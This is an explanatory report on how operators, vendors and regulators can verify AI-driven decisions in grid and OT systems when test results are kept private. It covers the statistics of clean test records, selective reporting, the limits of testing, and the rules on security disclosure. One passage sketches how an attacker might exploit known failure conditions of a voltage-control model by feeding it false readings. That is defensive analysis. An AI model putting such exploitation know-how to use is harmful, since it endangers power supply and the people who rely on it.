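# Verifying AI Decisions in Critical Infrastructure When Evaluation Results Cannot Be Shared

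## AI in infrastructure control, and who holds the evidence

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and services that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Its operators automated much of it decades ago. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast, recommend operating actions and, in some cases, carry them out. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to the US energy grid, transport and communications.

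An AI-driven decision is an operating action that an AI system takes, or that a person takes on its recommendation. Verifying such a decision requires evidence that the system works in the conditions it will meet. That evidence includes test results, records of what the system did, design documents and reports of failures. Engineers call the work of producing and judging this evidence assurance.

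Verifying an AI system's decisions is difficult because the evidence is split among three parties, and each has reasons to keep its part to itself. The operator runs the infrastructure and uses the AI system, the vendor supplies the system or the model inside it, and the regulator oversees the operator. EU law calls the operator the deployer and the supplier of the system the provider.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

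Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps, circuit breakers and railway signals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts building automation and door-access systems as OT in its announcement of the latest draft of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). Unlike in ordinary information technology (IT), a wrong command in OT can have physical effects, such as cutting off a street's electricity or overfilling a tank, which nobody can undo by restoring a file.

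Engineers commonly assign the devices in such a system to levels of the Purdue model, which run from the physical process at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. Researchers at Purdue University developed the model in the early 1990s. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners abroad, matches AI uses to these levels. The table lists one use for each level.

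| Level | What sits there | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move valves or switches | Sensor readings supply the data that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small rugged computers that regulate one process automatically | A lightweight model inside the controller spots anomalies |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and screens for one process, including SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) | A model scans SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
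| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee a whole site or region, and databases of past measurements | A model predicts from the stored data when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | The company's ordinary IT | A model searches OT and IT data together for signs of a cyberattack |

Most of the AI at levels 0 to 3 is predictive. It learns from past measurements to forecast a value or classify readings as normal or abnormal. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT, mostly belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from its OT network. The agencies want LLMs kept away from anything more delicate because they can produce plausible but false readings or answers. The agencies also judge that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

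### Systems that advise and systems that act

The harm a bad output can do depends on the level, but also a good deal on whether the AI system advises or acts.

An advisory system might read a generator's measurements, without any power to change them, and recommend a date for taking the machine out of service. An engineer treats the recommendation like any other proposed change, which colleagues review before anyone touches the equipment, so a mistake has to get past several people. An acting system changes a setting or throws a switch itself, and CISA and its partners warn that problems can then escalate before staff notice them. They advise operators to limit such control unless a person is "in the loop", meaning able to approve or stop the action. Where AI does update control logic, they recommend requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a reading crosses a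 safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees.

In practice, the line between advising and acting is less firm. The same agencies worry that staff who rely on AI will pay less attention to the plant and lose the skill of running it by hand. If operators accept every recommendation for a year, the advisory system is in effect making the decisions, and a record of their approvals would be weak evidence that anyone checked the recommendations.

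### The guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries issued the guidance on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is the closest thing to a common international position on AI in OT, but the agencies state that any action under it is voluntary.

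The agencies wrote the document for infrastructure owners and operators. It focuses on machine learning, LLMs and AI agents (software that uses such models to act on its own), though the agencies think the advice may also suit older statistical methods and rule-based automation. "Safety" in the document always means functional safety, or whether the plant might injure people or damage property.

The advice has four principles. The first is to understand AI, including how it fails, and to train staff to check its outputs against something independent, such as a voltage reading or a vibration sensor. The second is to consider whether OT is the right place for AI, since an established tool may do the job with less complexity. The third is to set up governance and assurance. The agencies advise operators to test the system first on equipment built for tests, then in realistic set-ups that include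 real hardware, and only then in live operation. The fourth is to build in oversight and failsafes. Operators should log the inputs and outputs of the AI components, and set in advance the thresholds at which control reverts to conventional automation or to people.

A worked example under the second principle shows how far this is from a test that an outsider could check. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets numerical targets for the business results: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in overall equipment effectiveness. For the predictions themselves, it requires only that failure detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare", with no number for either. A business case may not need those numbers, but nobody could verify the system against requirements that lack them.

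The agencies acknowledge two larger gaps, one of which concerns audits. They write that AI decisions can be difficult to trace or explain, which complicates a regulator's audit, and that a solid audit trail may be hard to produce even where the rules require one. Researchers are developing tools that make a model's reasoning easier to follow, but the agencies call it an open question whether those tools would be adequate for OT.

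The other gap is in standards, because existing international technical standards for AI are broadly written for IT environments. The guidance directs operators to three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, but judging by their titles, two cover the cyber security of AI models and systems and the third covers the security of the data supply chain. An operator could follow all three and still not know how often its model gives the wrong answer. The agencies add that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires.

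### NIST's planned profile

NIST has begun work that might fill part of the gap. It released its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary method for managing the risks of AI, in January 2023 and is now revising it. A "profile" applies the framework to a particular technology or field. On 7 April 2026, NIST released *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page plan for a profile on critical infrastructure.

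The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific risk-management practices, and then to help them explain their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. Sheh and Stanley list needs that are particular to infrastructure, including deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output) and graceful degradation, where a system in trouble loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. They also plan to support rigorous testing. One of their example systems monitors a plant, and its operator watches for changes that take the plant outside the conditions in which the AI has been verified. Another is a diagnostic assistant that uses a bill of materials, a list of the components inside an AI product, to give reasons that an auditor can trace.

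The plan, though, mostly describes how operators communicate requirements to vendors. On how vendors provide evidence to operators, it includes only a line about promoting "visibility and collaboration" across the supply chain, and it does not specify who may see a test result. That may change as the work continues. On the web page for its *Concept Note*, NIST invites people from every sector and every part of the supply chain to join a community of interest and comment.

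Sheh and Stanley gave no date for a draft, and none had turned up in news coverage by early December 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the institute's topic page on AI, still listed the concept note after an update on 30 September. (The page has its odd title because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs the institute to adopt the term "super intelligence", as NIST explains.)

NIST's security guide for OT could also include such advice. In January, NIST was considering adding material on AI to the guide, according to the trade site Executive Gov. The summary of changes that NIST released with the September draft has no entry for AI, though it may not list every change.

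### Which party holds which evidence

The vendor has the results of the tests it ran during development, and it knows what data it trained the model on, which version each customer has and what faults have been found. Operators do not seem to get this information routinely, since CISA and its partners tell them to demand much of it. They advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to give explicit details of AI features, and to ask where the vendor hosts the models and how it tested them. They also think a vendor should tell its customers when it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so an operator may have to ask whether a device contains a model.

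The vendor also knows more than the operator after the sale. A security standard called CIP-010 requires many North American grid companies to keep a record of how certain systems are configured. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post from September 2026, points out that a vendor can update a model and change how the tool behaves without altering anything in that record. The company's change review process may then never detect the update, and its test results describe a model it no longer runs.

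The operator holds the results of its own tests, its network diagrams and settings, its sensor measurements, and the logs of what the AI system recommended or did. Without this information about the site, the vendor's figures can mislead, even when the vendor reports them honestly.

Suppose a vendor has shown that its model catches 95% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours. At a site where one hour in 1,000 has a fault, 100,000 hours of operation contain 100 faults, and the model catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 healthy hours, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. At a less reliable site, where one hour in 50 has a fault, the same model catches 1,900 faults and raises 980 false alarms, so about 66% of its alarms are real. The vendor's test results are the same for both sites. Whether staff should trust an alarm depends on how common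 faults are at their site, and only the operator has that number. The agencies therefore want operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones.

Regulators generally get their evidence secondhand, from filings that companies are required to make, such as licence applications, compliance reports and notices of outages or accidents. They seldom have the model and were usually not present at the tests. Because many operators file with them, they may notice similar incidents in several places when no single company could. But a bad recommendation that an alert engineer refused may go unrecorded outside the control room because it caused no incident to report, and a report on an outage need not mention that an AI system was involved.

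The AI field as a whole has no settled way to pool knowledge of incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people, lists sharing incident information as future work, along with how to divide responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users.

### Five companies and one model

A fictional electricity distribution company illustrates the division. It takes power from the high-voltage grid and delivers it along local lines. Voltage falls along a line as customers draw current and rises where rooftop solar panels feed power in. The company must keep the voltage within a permitted range at every customer's connection, so it adjusts transformers, which set the voltage at the head of a line, and switches capacitor banks, which raise it further along.

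Five such companies have bought the same AI model from one vendor to do this switching. The model reads measurements through each company's SCADA system, at level 2 of the Purdue model, and operates the equipment without waiting for approval. The agencies advise operators to limit systems that act in this way.

Each company tests the model on 600 simulated scenarios drawn from its own network before relying on it. A scenario might be a hot evening with every air conditioner running, clouds crossing a district full of solar panels, or a sensor stuck at yesterday's value. The model fails a scenario if its switching leaves any customer outside the permitted band. Each company chooses its own scenarios, runs the test in private and keeps the results.

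The five distribution companies have each run 600 scenarios, 3,000 in total, but each has seen only its own. The vendor has its development tests, but it has not seen the companies' networks or how its model performed on them. The regulator has a filing from each company stating that it tested the system, and will hear about any outage serious enough to report. A sixth distribution company that is thinking of buying the same model can see only what the vendor chooses to show it.

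## What an outsider must know to verify an AI-driven decision

If the vendor sends the sixth company a one-page certificate with the model's name and the word "pass", the company's engineers could take it as support for three different claims: that the model performs well in general, that the installed system will be safe on their own network, or that a particular switching decision was sound. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

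*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system, and treats it separately from the ability to evaluate the system. A verifier therefore needs a claim to start from. The claim has to be precise because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions (National Research Council, *Software for Dependable Systems*, 2007).

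### The model, the site and the decision

The vendor's development tests help show whether the model performs well in general. A low failure rate across many kinds of simulated network is good evidence that the model has learned how voltage responds to switching. But once installed, the model works alongside the distribution company's sensors, SCADA link, transformers of various ages and control room, and any of these can turn a correct output into a bad outcome. A command may arrive late, or a capacitor bank may be out for repair while the model's data still show it as available.

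*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) treats safety as largely meaningful only in the context of a system, although properties of a single component can bear on it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that attention has been moving in the wrong direction, from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Whether a model is safe to use can depend more on whether other equipment blocks dangerous commands than on how good the model is.

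Methods for testing whole systems are less settled than methods for testing models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) coordinates an AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluators should test AI systems but have not settled how.

The evidence that a system is safe at its site comes mostly from the operator. It includes tests on the operator's own equipment, an analysis of what could go wrong, records of how the sensors fail, and a plan for returning to manual control. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) limits its main claim to a system "while operating within its defined scope". Somebody therefore has to write down that scope, such as the range of solar output and the number of sensors that may fail at once, before a test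 can provide evidence for that claim.

Some knowledge about a site is never written down. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls visiting a chemical company that had just installed a central control room and got less control over the plant than it expected. Experienced staff had been noticing early signs of trouble as they walked around, such as a change of sound or a whiff of oil, which they could no longer detect from the control room. An AI system that reads only SCADA data misses these signs too, as does an outsider who reads only a test report.

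Even a system that is acceptably safe at its site will make some bad decisions. To judge whether switching off a capacitor bank at 18:40 was sound, an engineer needs the readings the model received, the model version, the command it issued and the state of the network at that moment. The engineer can then check the command with a power-flow calculation, which works out the voltages from the physics.

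The outcome does not reliably show whether a decision was sound. The voltage may have stayed within the permitted band only because a cloud passed over, and a sensible command may have failed because a switch jammed. Test results support only a starting presumption about a particular decision. If the model fails one scenario in 1,000, most of its decisions are probably fine, but this one could be an exception. One good decision is also weak evidence that the model is reliable, because it is only one successful trial.

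### What a bare "pass" leaves out

The sixth company needs seven pieces of information before the certificate means much. A standardised test report would fix fields like these in advance.

| What the recipient needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The version tested | The vendor tested last year's model and is selling this year's |
| The test conditions | Every scenario was a mild day with working sensors |
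| The definition of failure | One tester counts any customer outside the band, and another counts only those outside it for an hour |
| The number of trials | Ten clean trials and 10,000 clean trials both earn a "pass" |
| Who ran the trials | Someone who gains from a pass chose the scenarios and judged the doubtful cases |
| Every run made | The vendor reports the fifth run and leaves out four failed ones |
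| What has changed since | A new solar farm has altered the network, or an update has altered the model |

Test conditions can change a result even when the system stays the same. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Both results are correct for their samples, but in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time. Wiesbrock proposes modelling how often each situation occurs where the system will work, and drawing test cases in the same proportions. The paper works through the method for automatic trains, with distributions for the weather, the curves of the track and the signals beside it.

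The example also shows why a breakdown is useful. A buyer who has either tester's separate figures for cats and dogs can reweight them for the local mix, which is impossible with only the total. Similarly, with failure rates for each type of scenario (hot evenings, passing clouds, stuck sensors), the sixth company could make at least a rough estimate of the failure rate on its own network.

The number of recorded failures also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. When a study reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. A distribution company that reads its customers' voltages once an hour will miss most ten-minute excursions, so its record will look better than that of a company that reads them every minute.

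A pass may also refer to a standard that the vendor chose. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), separates checking a developer's own claims from testing a system against independent criteria. Checking claims has practical advantages, because it lends itself to yes-or-no findings and because consumer protection law often provides remedies against false claims. But a true claim can still be too weak. For example, a vendor might truthfully claim that its model keeps 99% of customers within the voltage band when the rules require 100%.

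A 2024 outage shows why the last row of the table, on later changes, matters. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration update that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. As Shaw paraphrases its initial analysis, the company had validated its last code release in February, the code had been fine for months, and it released only data that night. This defence would be weak for an AI system, because its behaviour comes largely from data. A recipient therefore needs to know about changes to the model's learned parameters, settings and alarm thresholds, as well as to the code.

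### How much a clean record is worth

Each of the five distribution companies ran 600 scenarios. Suppose none of them saw a failure. The true failure rate may still be above zero, since a model that rarely fails can get through 600 scenarios by luck. But the companies can calculate how high the rate could be before 600 scenarios without a failure became implausible.

If the model fails a fraction *p* of scenarios and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. For 600 trials, the bound is 0.5%.

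The bound is an upper limit and can be far above the true rate. A short test gives a high bound even for a perfect system. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make the side effect seem more common than it is.

If the five companies pool their records, they have 3,000 clean trials and can bound the failure rate at 0.1% without running another test. For a network that meets a situation like one of these scenarios once a day, a failure rate of 0.5% would mean nearly two failures a year, and a rate of 0.1% would mean one every two or three years. If a company keeps its record to itself, neither it nor its regulator can rule out the higher rate.

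Withholding results does more harm when the results are bad. Suppose one of five companies saw three failures in its 600 trials and told nobody, while the other four reported no failures.

| Record | Trials | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with a clean record | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| All five, if all are clean | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Four clean companies, with the fifth silent | 2,400 | 0 | 0.125% |
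| All five, with the fifth's three failures | 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
| The fifth company alone | 600 | 3 | 1.3% |

The four published records suggest a failure rate of at most 0.125%, less than half the 0.26% that the full record supports. (With three failures the rule of three no longer applies. The bound is then the rate at which three or fewer failures in 3,000 trials would have a 5% chance.)

An outsider should ask how many companies ran the test as well as how many reported it. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries to show why this matters. If 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, that is better evidence that burglary is rare than if 10% do, provided that they are truthful. But the argument is weaker if people stay silent because of what they have seen. A company with three failures has more reason to stay silent than a company with none, so reports from four companies out of five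 may leave out the worst result.

The full record also shows that all three failures occurred at the fifth company, which an outsider could not learn from the pooled figure. If the five sites were alike, the chance of all three failures falling at the same company would be only one in 25. This does not prove that the fifth network is different, but it is a reason to look for something unusual about it, such as older sensors or more solar power. If the sixth company's network resembles the fifth, 1.3% is the more relevant bound.

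Adding the records together is legitimate only if all five companies tested the same version of the model, counted failures in the same way, and have comparable sites. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Wiesbrock's reweighting partly solves this problem, but only for someone who knows how often each situation occurs at both sites.

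Finally, the trials must be independent. If all five companies had bought the same library of 600 scenarios, a model that always gives the same output for the same input would get the same results at every company, and the 3,000 trials would provide no more evidence than 600. The same problem arises to a lesser degree when one company tests 50 slight variations of a single hot evening.

These conditions make pooling harder than adding up ten numbers. Cryptographic methods can total the trials and failures without revealing any company's own count, but someone still has to establish that the counts can validly be combined. To establish this, the companies may have to disclose the software version and facts about their networks, which can be more sensitive than the number of failures. Evaluation methods for individual products are beginning to include such statistics. *Statistical Confidence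 in Functional Correctness* (2026), for example, combines sampling and inference with capability analysis, a way to check whether a process stays within its tolerances, and tries the approach on AI products from two companies.

### Choosing the best run

The arithmetic so far assumes that the reader sees every trial. Consider a system that fails 1% of cases and a test that requires it to pass all 100 cases. The chance of a clean run is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the vendor makes five attempts with fresh cases each time, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.63^5, or 90%. The vendor can then send out an accurate report of one clean run.

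A reader who applies the rule of three to that report would conclude that the failure rate is at most 3%. The conclusion happens to be true for this system, but the reasoning is invalid. A system that fails 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of a run with no failures in one attempt, and about a 22% chance of at least one such run in five. The confidence level is therefore about 78% rather than 95%, and the reader could not tell this from the report. With the results of all five runs, the reader would have 500 cases and, in the example of the 1% system, would expect about five failures.

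This can happen without dishonesty. If five vendors with equally flawed systems each run the test once, there is the same 90% chance that at least one gets a clean result, and that vendor will advertise it. A buyer who hears only from vendors with clean results is in the same position as the reader of the selected report.

Retesting is often legitimate, since a vendor that finds a fault ought to repair it and test again. But the earlier runs still matter, partly because the repair may not have worked. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software reliability either assume perfect repairs or average out the setbacks, although an attempted repair can introduce a new fault. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair. The new test also needs new cases. If the vendor adjusts the model until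 it passes the same 100 cases, a clean run shows little more than that the model can handle those 100.

UK AISI's network agrees that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and should report their methods and choices. These practices would help, but a reader also needs a count of the attempts, kept so that the vendor could not reduce it afterwards.

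### Failures too rare to find by testing

More sharing helps with failure rates of one in 1,000, but no realistic amount of testing is enough for much rarer failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) describes a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

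Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They consider an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and has watched it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure.

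Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and 130th failures. Testers needed nearly 12 times as much running time to get less than a fourfold improvement.

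Many infrastructure decisions have easier targets than aircraft controls. Under the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Each of the five companies would have to run 6,000, ten times as many as it did, which may well be feasible in a simulator. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their billion-to-one target needs 1.14 million years of testing for a system that handles ten inputs a second, 31.7 years for one that handles an input every hour, and 16 days for one that handles an input every month. An AI system that advises on maintenance once a month looks closer to the last case than to a flight computer. Butler and Finelli consider these figures optimistic, though, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone also has to check whether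 each answer is right.

That problem has become more important as computers have got faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument after 20 years and accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. The doubt is then about whether to trust the test harness, the software that feeds the system its simulated inputs, and the test oracle, which judges whether each output is correct. If real sensors stick in a way that the simulator never reproduces, passing a million simulated scenarios is no evidence that the system can handle that fault. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

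Building several versions of a program and letting them vote does not reliably avoid the problem, because the versions can fail together. If three versions each failed once in a million executions, and failed independently, they would produce a wrong majority only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. The five distribution companies are in a worse position because they all run the same model, so a flaw exposed by a heatwave could affect all five networks on the same evening.

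### What design evidence adds

If a test is too short to justify strong confidence, the rest of that confidence has to come from what the assessor already had reason to believe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, must more or less believe in the million hours before testing begins. Design evidence, meaning evidence about how engineers built the system and why it should work, is supposed to justify that belief.

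A developer's record can give an outsider some confidence in a new system, but only a limited amount. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the assessor had no earlier opinion, the expected chance of success for the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%. That is respectable for most purposes, but the remaining 8% chance of failure is far higher than one in a billion. The estimate also depends on the new system being similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

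Mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. An engineer might prove that a controller never sends two contradictory commands at once. But a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining a good development record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, though in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis the gain is not dramatic.

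Secrecy weakens design evidence as well as test results. To judge a proof or a development method, engineers need to know how often systems built that way later failed. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and they call for ways to counter "market-driven incentives to secrecy".

Much of the usual design evidence does not exist for an AI model. Wiesbrock explains that a neural network adjusts many parameters to fit its training examples, so an engineer who finds an error cannot trace it to a faulty line of code and correct it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for AI. They prefer to trust the model as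 little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes.

In the voltage example, a guard could be a small conventional program that runs a power-flow calculation on each command and blocks any that would push a customer's voltage outside the permitted band. An outsider could examine the program's design, test it thoroughly and perhaps prove some of its properties without seeing the vendor's evaluation results for the model. Using such a guard seems the most promising way to reduce how much anyone needs to know about the AI.

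A guard that checks the model's commands will approve a wrong one if both rely on the same stuck sensor. A guard that can only block commands also cannot help when the model fails to respond to a voltage drop. To rely on the guard, an outsider would need to know which sensors it uses, what limits it enforces and when it gives way to manual control, but these details would also help an attacker.

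## Security reasons and secrecy laws that keep results private

An operator might refuse to publish its guard's sensor list and voltage limits because attackers could use them, and many operators would give the same reason for withholding test results. The argument has three premises: evaluation results reveal where a system fails, attackers can use that knowledge, and withholding it prevents more harm than it causes by delaying repairs. Whether these premises are true depends largely on how much detail the operator would share.

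### What an attacker could learn

Suppose the fifth distribution company investigates its three failures and finds that they all happened on windy afternoons with broken cloud. When a cloud covers the solar panels, the voltage falls, and the model connects capacitor banks to raise it. A minute later the sun comes out, the panels return to full output with the capacitors still connected, and the voltage rises above the permitted band.

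If the company published only its pass rate, 597 of 600 scenarios, an attacker would learn that the model sometimes fails, which is true of almost any model. A very poor pass rate might help someone choose a target, but it would not reveal when or how to attack.

An attacker would want a list of the conditions under which the AI fails, such as "broken cloud, strong wind, solar panels supplying at least 40% of demand". Even a breakdown of failures by type of scenario, which a buyer needs to estimate the failure rate on its own network, would show that cloud is the weak spot.

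The raw test data reveal even more, because they include a model of the network, the readings in every scenario and the commands that followed. An attacker could use them to rehearse an attack. They would also help with attacks that don't involve AI, because they show which lines and transformers have the least spare capacity.

An attacker who knows the failure conditions still needs a way to exploit them. They could wait for a forecast of the right cloud conditions and time another attack to coincide, or send the model false readings that look like passing clouds. An intruder who controls the SCADA link could send false readings, but could probably also operate the switches directly and would not need the flaw. The knowledge is most useful to attackers who can alter the model's inputs but cannot operate the switches, for example by tampering with customers' solar inverters. These are only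 some of the possible attackers, though perhaps not a small share.

There is some evidence that attackers can steal engineering data. Indicated ISO/RTOs and Indicated Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) describes a 2022 attack on the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy that exposed transmission data and model files from utility projects. Six organisations that run regional grids and eight utilities that own transmission lines submitted the petition to the US energy regulator. The breach was reportedly contained, so it does not show that anyone has used such files to attack a grid.

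The petitioners also worry that disclosures that look harmless individually may reveal sensitive information when analysed together. This could apply even to pass rates. If all five companies published theirs every month, someone might work out the cloud problem by comparing them with public weather records.

### What government bodies advise withholding

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to prioritise protecting two types of OT data. The first is engineering configuration data, which include network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams, schematics, operating sequences and safety-related information. The agencies consider these data highly valuable to attackers for a long time. The second is ephemeral data, which are measurements such as voltages, temperatures, pressures and flow rates that can reveal what an organisation is doing. A model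 trained on such measurements may retain them in statistical form long after they would otherwise have stopped being useful. If the fifth company sent its readings to the vendor for retraining, the copies other customers run could contain traces of them.

The agencies do not name evaluation results as a separate type. Raw test data would contain both types they name, and a list of failure conditions might count as safety-related information, but a pass rate contains neither type.

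Canada's AI safety institute deals with evaluation results directly, in a post for the measurement network that UK AISI coordinates. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, but lists material that evaluators may need to withhold:

- datasets with safety-critical contents, such as detailed instructions for a cyberattack
- findings from adversarial testing, where testers try to make a system misbehave, if these would help malicious people
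- test sets that developers might use to train later models, which would make the tests useless

When a dataset is too dangerous to share, the institute suggests that evaluators instead share how they built and validated it, along with metadata and possibly synthetic examples. The fifth company could similarly reproduce the cloud problem on an invented network and share the reproduction.

The institute proposes holding back part of a test set to keep those cases out of training, and it acknowledges that evaluators still debate how much to hold back. Held-back cases are also useful after a repair, because a retest needs new cases. The fifth company could give the vendor its three failed scenarios and keep a new set of cloudy-afternoon scenarios for the retest.

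How much to disclose also depends on the audience. The institute would give the public the least detail and let trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, see more under appropriate controls. Developers and "system owners" may need the full findings, including vulnerabilities, to make the system safer. The institute was writing mainly about LLMs, and it is not clear which of these groups would include the other four distribution companies, because they own systems that contain the same model but not the system that the fifth company tested.

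### Whether secrecy prevents more harm than it causes

Software security specialists have argued for decades about whether to publish flaws, and many have settled on coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, allows a fixed time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. The deadline matters because attackers may find the flaw on their own, and a vendor under no pressure may keep delaying the repair. CISA and its partners assume such policies are in place and also want AI vendors to give notice about improper advice.

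A 90-day deadline may be too short for OT. Retraining a model and testing it again on five networks could take longer, and operators cannot always interrupt a service to install an update. This is a reason to delay publication, but it does not justify keeping the problem from the vendor or from the other operators, who can act before a repair is available. For example, a company that knows about the cloud problem can return to conventional voltage control on windy afternoons.

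The cloud problem differs from most software security flaws in another way, which favours sharing. Most security flaws do no damage until somebody exploits them, so secrecy gives some protection while it lasts. Ordinary weather can trigger the cloud problem without an attacker. If the fifth company says nothing, it may make an attack on all five networks a little less likely, but it leaves the other four exposed to the weather.

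The case for secrecy is stronger when only an attack could cause the failure. Suppose testers found that the model disconnected every capacitor bank when it received a sequence of false readings that no real network would produce. The other companies would also have this flaw, but none would trigger it by accident, so it would be reasonable to tell fewer people.

### Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information

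In the United States, several laws let companies give sensitive information to the government without making it public. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, runs the program that protects Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII).

*Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) contains two overlapping definitions. The first covers information that FERC or the Department of Energy has designated as relating to critical parts of the bulk-power system, which is roughly the high-voltage grid and the generation that keeps it reliable. The Energy Department's rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) excludes local distribution, so the five companies' networks would not qualify under this definition. The second covers "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed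 design information" about energy infrastructure and expressly includes distribution. The information must be potentially useful for planning an attack and must give more than the infrastructure's general location.

The fifth company's list of failure conditions probably meets that definition as vulnerability information, and its raw test data as engineering information, but a pass rate alone probably does not. A company that files a report has to justify the label, separate the sensitive parts where feasible and supply a redacted public version, so the pass rate could be public while the rest stays confidential. A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it.

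CEII is exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws, but several groups can obtain it, including federal employees who need it for their work, parties to a FERC case who sign a protective agreement, and others who show a particular need and sign a non-disclosure agreement. FERC can also share it with state authorities, the industry's information-sharing centres and other grid operators. It normally gives the company that submitted the information five business days' notice before releasing it, but can skip this in an emergency. The rules limit only disclosure, so FERC may act on what it reads.

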